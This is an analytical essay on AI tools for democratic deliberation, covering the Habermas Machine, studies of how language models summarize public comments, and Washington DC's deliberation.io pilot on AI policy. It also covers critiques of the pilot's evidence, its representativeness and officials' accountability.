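The best-known system for generating consensus is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *Science* by Tessler et al. (2024). The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* explains the procedure (the GovLab is separate from Tsai's lab). Three to five people each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and the system predicts how each person would rank them and selects the draft with the highest predicted support. Participants then criticize the statement, and the model revises it.

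More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in tests of the Habermas Machine. They endorsed its statements more strongly than those of human mediators, preferring them 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Dynamic Deliberation has much less published evidence behind it. The Habermas Machine also gives people a way to change the wording of statements, unlike a simple vote.

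However, its participants communicate through the machine, not with each other. According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, finding consensus without human interaction isn't deliberation, and democracy also requires people to explore their conflicts. This objection is weaker against deliberation.io, where people read and vote on each other's comments, but it still has some force because they aren't allowed to reply.

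Members of the DeepMind team have since addressed such questions in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, including how to tell whether mediation is fair to everyone. Other DeepMind researchers have studied real-time group discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 879 people who discussed by text how to divide money among charities.

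### What summaries leave out

On Stanford's page for the project, Enríquez, Pentland and colleagues also list "policy synthesis" among deliberation.io's tools. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper Tsai did not co-write, Pentland and Pei helped to test how well language models summarize public comments.

The researchers asked ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and 300 Americans answered each, giving 3,000 written opinions. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and how useful it would be to policymakers. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. All 18 represented minority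 opinions less well than majority ones. The order in which a model received the opinions also affected its summary.

The automated judge is a limitation because its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next-best model). Its ranking of the five original models matched the human ranking least well on representativeness, the measure that matters most here.

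Some gap is also unavoidable. If 15 of 300 residents worry about wheelchair access at the new bus stops and 150 worry about traffic, a short summary should probably give wheelchair access less space. Leaving it out completely would be a serious failure, because the council would then have no reason to ask about it. Linking each point to the original comments and listing any omitted concerns could help prevent this.

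A statement can also be too vague to represent anyone. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a linguistic anthropologist's critique of Polis, examines an experiment in which the platform's developers had Anthropic's Claude write consensus statements based on comments from a 2018 discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One of Claude's statements began, "Access to healthcare and economic opportunity is important for any community." The residents had agreed on more pointed comments. They voted 143 to 4 in favor of one that said developers who stood to profit were "calling the shots" and that more citizens should be involved in development. By 509 to 23, they agreed that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it.

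Connor calls the likely result "illusions of consensus", in which a group seems to agree but has agreed on nothing anyone could act on. Claude's statements mostly described what "we" should do, while the residents' comments put obligations on local government. Losing those obligations is serious by the standards of Tsai's earlier research on officials' obligations to their neighbors.

The example is limited as evidence because residents never voted on Claude's statements, and Claude wrote them from a summary that had already dropped most of the detail. The experiment also dates from 2023, and current models with better instructions might well name the developers and the officials. Connor also objects to the idea that people's votes contain hidden agreement that software can find. A Dutch civic association gave up on Polis for a similar reason. Its leader saw no substantive connection between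 the comments the software had labeled as consensus.

That objection applies to discovered consensus as well as generated consensus, and it seems too strong. Bowling Green residents overwhelmingly agreed that officials with conflicts of interest should abstain, and counting votes was a good way to find that out. But a count can't settle what "connections to a project" means or who would enforce the rule. Residents and officials would still have to discuss those questions, which would be hard on a platform without replies.

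## Citizen involvement in AI policy: the argument, the Washington pilot and the critics

The Washington pilot combined two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI can help citizens govern, for instance by letting thousands of residents discuss a city budget. The second is that citizens should help govern AI, for instance by deciding whether a city may use it to screen benefit applications. Tsai has argued at length for the first idea but has said much less in support of the second.

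### Governing with AI

In a joint presentation with Pentland to the Boston Global Forum on April 30, 2024, Tsai said she would switch from "the governance of AI" to "governance with AI". She argued that small groups could make decisions together, but larger societies had to send representatives, whose interests sometimes differ from those of the people they represent. This allows corruption and lets elites take control. Tsai said that digital platforms now offer "direct democracy at scale". She cited experiments, some with tens of millions of people, which suggest that large networks of non-experts can make good practical decisions.

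Tsai and Pentland make a more careful claim in *Rediscovering the Pleasures of Pluralism*, the essay they published that September. In the excerpts on MIT GovLab's site, they write that large networks can do this under certain conditions, including shared knowledge among people with similar concerns and information about what those people did recently and how it turned out. AI policy often fails to meet these conditions. Residents can see whether a bus lane has slowed deliveries, but they would need the city to publish an algorithm's errors to know whether it had wrongly rejected their neighbors' benefit claims.

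Better technology would not be enough if people didn't want to take part. Tsai and Pentland describe Americans turning away from local problems, such as empty storefronts, towards national politics, where party loyalty now overlaps with religion, race and even choice of grocery store. Reviving local politics might help, but many towns lean so heavily towards one party that it could also reinforce the divide. Tsai and Pentland therefore want to connect people in different places as well. They add that people still talk about politics online, but not because they need to reach agreement as a group.

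In a profile for MIT's magazine *Spectrum*, Tsai recalled asking a student how classmates handle heated topics. The student said they leave the channel or, in person, the room. Tsai asked how people who keep leaving will make the decisions that affect everyone. Americans may be more willing to deliberate than this exchange suggests. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, examined cases in California, Bowling Green and Fort Collins, Colorado, and concluded that people are ready to join well-designed deliberations and accept the results, though with concerns about representativeness and accountability.

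By 2026 Tsai was putting more weight on the dangers of AI. At an MIT forum on May 12, 2026, she said that AI in many ways runs against the norms a healthy democracy needs, according to MIT SHASS's *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*. She said designers must know the values democracy rests on: "agency, political equality, mutual respect, inclusion, and autonomy". Chara Podimata presented research at the forum that shows how AI could undermine political equality. Podimata's team studied 12 major language models during the 2024 presidential campaign and found that their answers varied dramatically with the user's stated demographics and political leanings.

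This is a change of emphasis rather than of position. Tsai had already listed risks in 2024, and in 2026 she still cited the Socratic chatbot as an example of AI that can help democracy, if designers follow the right principles and test the results. A few remarks on a panel are also weak evidence that she changed her mind. Another panelist, Bailey Flanigan, was more skeptical and objected to using AI to reach consensus faster, because this loses "the rituals of how we come together and make decisions". The objection applies more to AI that drafts statements of common ground than to a chatbot that asks people for their reasons.

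### Governing AI

Tsai wants controls on AI in democratic life but mostly assigns them to governments and designers. In the essay, governments would regulate the platforms or public bodies would run them, and at the forum she spoke of designers' commitments. Neither proposal gives citizens a particular role in writing rules for AI.

Tsai wants people to take part in decisions that affect everyone, and AI affects everyone, so her premises support giving citizens a say in AI policy. Residents can judge whether a person should review every refusal of benefits without knowing how a language model works, just as bus riders can judge a timetable without being able to repair the engine. This answers the obvious objection that most people don't understand the technology.

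Washington chose AI as its topic for more practical reasons. In February 2024 Mayor Muriel Bowser signed an order that set out six values for the city government's use of AI and created an advisory group to hold public listening sessions about AI. According to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, MIT and Stanford approached the city's technology office with the idea for the platform. The city already had a series of meetings where it could try the platform.

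### The pilot

The research team began in March 2025 with deliberations about AI in education, held in person and online, according to The Stanford Daily. The city announced the public pilot on July 1. It said in the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025) that the tool would help gather a broad range of views and identify common ground. The city and the two university labs planned to analyze the data and share a report when the pilot ended.

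The listening session on the evening of July 15 began with breakout groups for homeowners, renters, parents and caregivers, and students and working professionals. The agenda from the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer gave them half an hour to discuss how they would like AI to improve their experience of getting city services in those roles. The program then moved to speeches and demonstrations, including one of deliberation.io, a platform where people could comment, vote and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

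The breakout question was how AI should improve services, not whether the city should use it. Someone who wanted more staff answering the phones, or no AI in decisions about benefits, had no obvious place to say so. According to The Stanford Daily, the officials' main conclusion was that citizens want AI to make it easier to deal with the government, a conclusion the question had almost guaranteed.

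StateScoop, writing after four months of use, described the platform as built around a different question: "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" But the city's slides for a November session, the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), present almost the same question as new. This was probably the start of the second pilot, which the team had planned for October. The new question is broader, but the answers would be hard to interpret, because a resident who answered "not at all" might oppose the technology or only public spending on it.

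The city counted "100+ residents" in its summary of the July session. It has not published an exact figure, and its count does not separate people in the room from people who used the website. No public total exists for the months of online use that followed.

The platform does not check whether participants live in Washington. Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, told StateScoop that this is an advantage because the city also wants to hear from commuters. Lula Chen, the MIT lab's research director, said that most users were DC residents and employees from all eight wards, with some people from Maryland and Virginia. The city could include commuters, who have a fair claim to be heard on many city services, and still verify who lives where. The pilot apparently did not meet Tsai's own standard that a platform should confirm who is entitled to take part.

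### What the city learned and did

Officials said every group wanted "no wrong front door", meaning a single way to reach city services without knowing which agency provides them. Homeowners wanted one profile of their property covering taxes and permits. Renters wanted a single chatbot for rights, benefits and requests, while parents and caregivers wanted help finding and registering for services. People also asked for plain language and secure data.

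These requests are specific enough to be useful. But the city reported them by breakout group, which suggests that much of the material came from conversations led by people rather than from the platform. An ordinary town hall with a good note-taker might have produced the same list. The session was also small enough to run as a town hall, so it did not test whether AI can help thousands of people deliberate.

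The technology office also concluded that the feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals. If so, residents endorsed something the city already intended to do, but this doesn't show that they influenced the decision.

In November 2025 the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer promised to give the advisory group a summary report and to use the findings in its spending decisions on AI and web portals. There is no public record that the report has appeared or that any policy has changed because of the pilot. The DC Council later asked the office to list every study or analysis it had requested, prepared, presented or contracted for in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September. In its *FY 2025-2026 Performance Oversight Response* (2026), the office answered that there were none. When the Council also asked how the office collects feedback from residents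 and what it had changed as a result, the office described its digital literacy workshops and did not mention the platform.

Other official accounts are no more specific. Miller (2026) told the Council in *Fiscal Year 2025 & 2026 Performance Oversight Hearing* that the platform had given residents a voice in AI policy, but named no finding or decision. The D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *AI Strategic Plan* cites the pilot only as an example of where ideas for AI tools come from. MIT GOV/LAB's *Digest 15* gives preliminary results for the four platform experiments but none for Washington.

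There may be an innocent explanation. The city promised the report only once the pilot was complete, and it had set no end date as of StateScoop's article. The universities may also be writing the analysis, in which case the office might not count it as its own. Still, the advisory group held a listening session for businesses in May 2026 without listing deliberation.io as part of it. The D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's announcement, *DC Government Hosts AI Public Listening Session for the Business Community* (2026), listed only panels and a facilitated feedback session.

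Miller told StateScoop that the public can scrutinize the project's data, but also that only the city's team and the researchers have access to it. Outsiders can't check the officials' account until someone publishes anonymized responses or at least a proper analysis of them.

### What an open consultation can establish

In October 2025, three months after the July session, a national deliberation on AI used a design better suited to measuring public opinion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes this Deliberative Poll, a kind of mini-public in which organizers survey participants before and after the discussions. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organizers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

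Participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in hiring, health care or housing. They discussed consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and use such systems. Legislatures have to decide these questions, and people can reasonably disagree about them.

The control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of outside events. Suppose support for human review of automated decisions rose from 50 to 65 percent among participants. If it also rose from 50 to 63 percent in the control group, outside events probably caused most of the change, but if it stayed at 50 percent there, the discussions probably did. The comparison works only if the two groups were similar to begin with, and small samples limit its precision. Even with random sampling, the margin of error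 for a figure near 50 percent is about 7 points with 202 people and about 14 points with 52.

Washington's data can't support this kind of inference, because participants volunteered and there was no control group. People who spend a July evening hearing about the city's AI plans are probably more interested in AI than their neighbors. People who distrust AI also have a reason to avoid an AI platform, so a consultation about AI may miss the critics whose views are most needed. More participants would not fix this. Even if 10,000 volunteers took part and 70 percent of them wanted a city chatbot, the share of all residents who want one might be very different.

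Miller says the platform's algorithms bring out a representative range of views instead of amplifying the loudest voices. At best, the algorithms can represent the range of views among those who took part.

An open consultation can still be a good way to find problems. If one renter had to call four offices about a broken boiler, the city learns of a problem worth fixing, even if the renter's experience isn't typical. But to find out how many residents would share more personal data in return for faster service, the city would need a representative sample. It could sensibly use an open platform to collect problems and proposals, then ask a representative group to weigh them.

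The representative group can also give officials more than a yes or no, including conditions a regulator can act on. In another Stanford deliberation, participants favored using AI agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial uses. Stanford FSI reports that they were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards such as privacy protections or user control.

The Stanford method involves only a few hundred participants, far from the mass participation Tsai has in mind, and legislators don't have to follow their conclusions. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the evidence that organized, moderated discussion reduces polarization comes from face-to-face events, so an online version with AI moderators needs separate evidence.

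### Berliner's critique

Daniel Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, mainly argues in his *Boston Review* essay *What AI Can't Do for Democracy* that better methods would not help much if officials had no reason to act on what they learned. He quotes Tsai and her colleagues on the "extraordinary new opportunities" that platforms and generative AI offer, as an example of the optimism he questions.

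Berliner accepts that politicians sometimes misjudge what the public wants, and that better information can correct this. But he thinks the deeper cause of unresponsive government is the distribution of power. If the people who want a change can't reward or punish officials, consulting more of them will do little, and may even do harm by giving an unresponsive government a "veneer of legitimacy". The Knight First Amendment Institute paper on AI and democratic publics makes a similar objection to mini-publics, arguing that they appeal to an implausible hope of removing power from democracy.

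Berliner also doubts that AI is equally useful for every kind of public input. In *Information Processing in Participatory Institutions*, Berliner explains that policymakers may want to learn about the public's preferences, problems or solutions, and that someone has to turn thousands of contributions into something they can use. AI can make some of this work much cheaper, while other parts need human attention and local knowledge. For example, software can easily count how many of 5,000 comments mention parking, but it may take someone who knows the neighborhood to see that complaints about parking near a clinic are really about a canceled bus route.

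Tsai offers one answer to the argument about power in her talk. If representatives serve themselves, citizens could make more decisions directly. But officials would have to agree to give up that power, and Berliner argues that they often have no incentive to do so.

Tsai's research in rural China offers a better answer, which starts from Berliner's point about incentives. Village officials paved roads partly to keep their standing in a temple or lineage they shared with their neighbors, not because they had learned from a survey what people wanted.

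A platform might create some of the same pressure if, for example, the city published the ten most popular proposals and a named official had to accept or reject each one within 60 days and give reasons. Ignoring residents would then be visible and embarrassing. This is an inference from Tsai's earlier work, and nobody has tested it on deliberation.io.

The Washington pilot had little of this pressure. Participants were anonymous, and the platform did not make them part of a lasting group with the officials. The group that received their views can only advise, and its members serve at the mayor's pleasure, according to the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC's AI Values*. Officials did return in November to tell the public what they had heard and to make specific promises that residents could hold them to. The Council could also apply pressure. It asked what the office had learned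 from residents, but the office did not mention the pilot in its written answer.

The pilot doesn't prove Berliner right either. Officials invited residents to speak, and there is no sign that they rejected a demand. The report could be missing because officials lacked the capacity to write it rather than the incentive to publish it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-aided deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

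The main problem is that the city had to change almost nothing in response to residents. They asked for easier access to services, and the city was already planning to make access easier. It would be more revealing to ask a question whose answer officials might dislike, such as whether to spend the $4.5 million on web portals or on staff to answer the phones. Miller has said the office is considering local budgets as a topic for the platform, which would give residents a chance to ask for something the city had not already planned.
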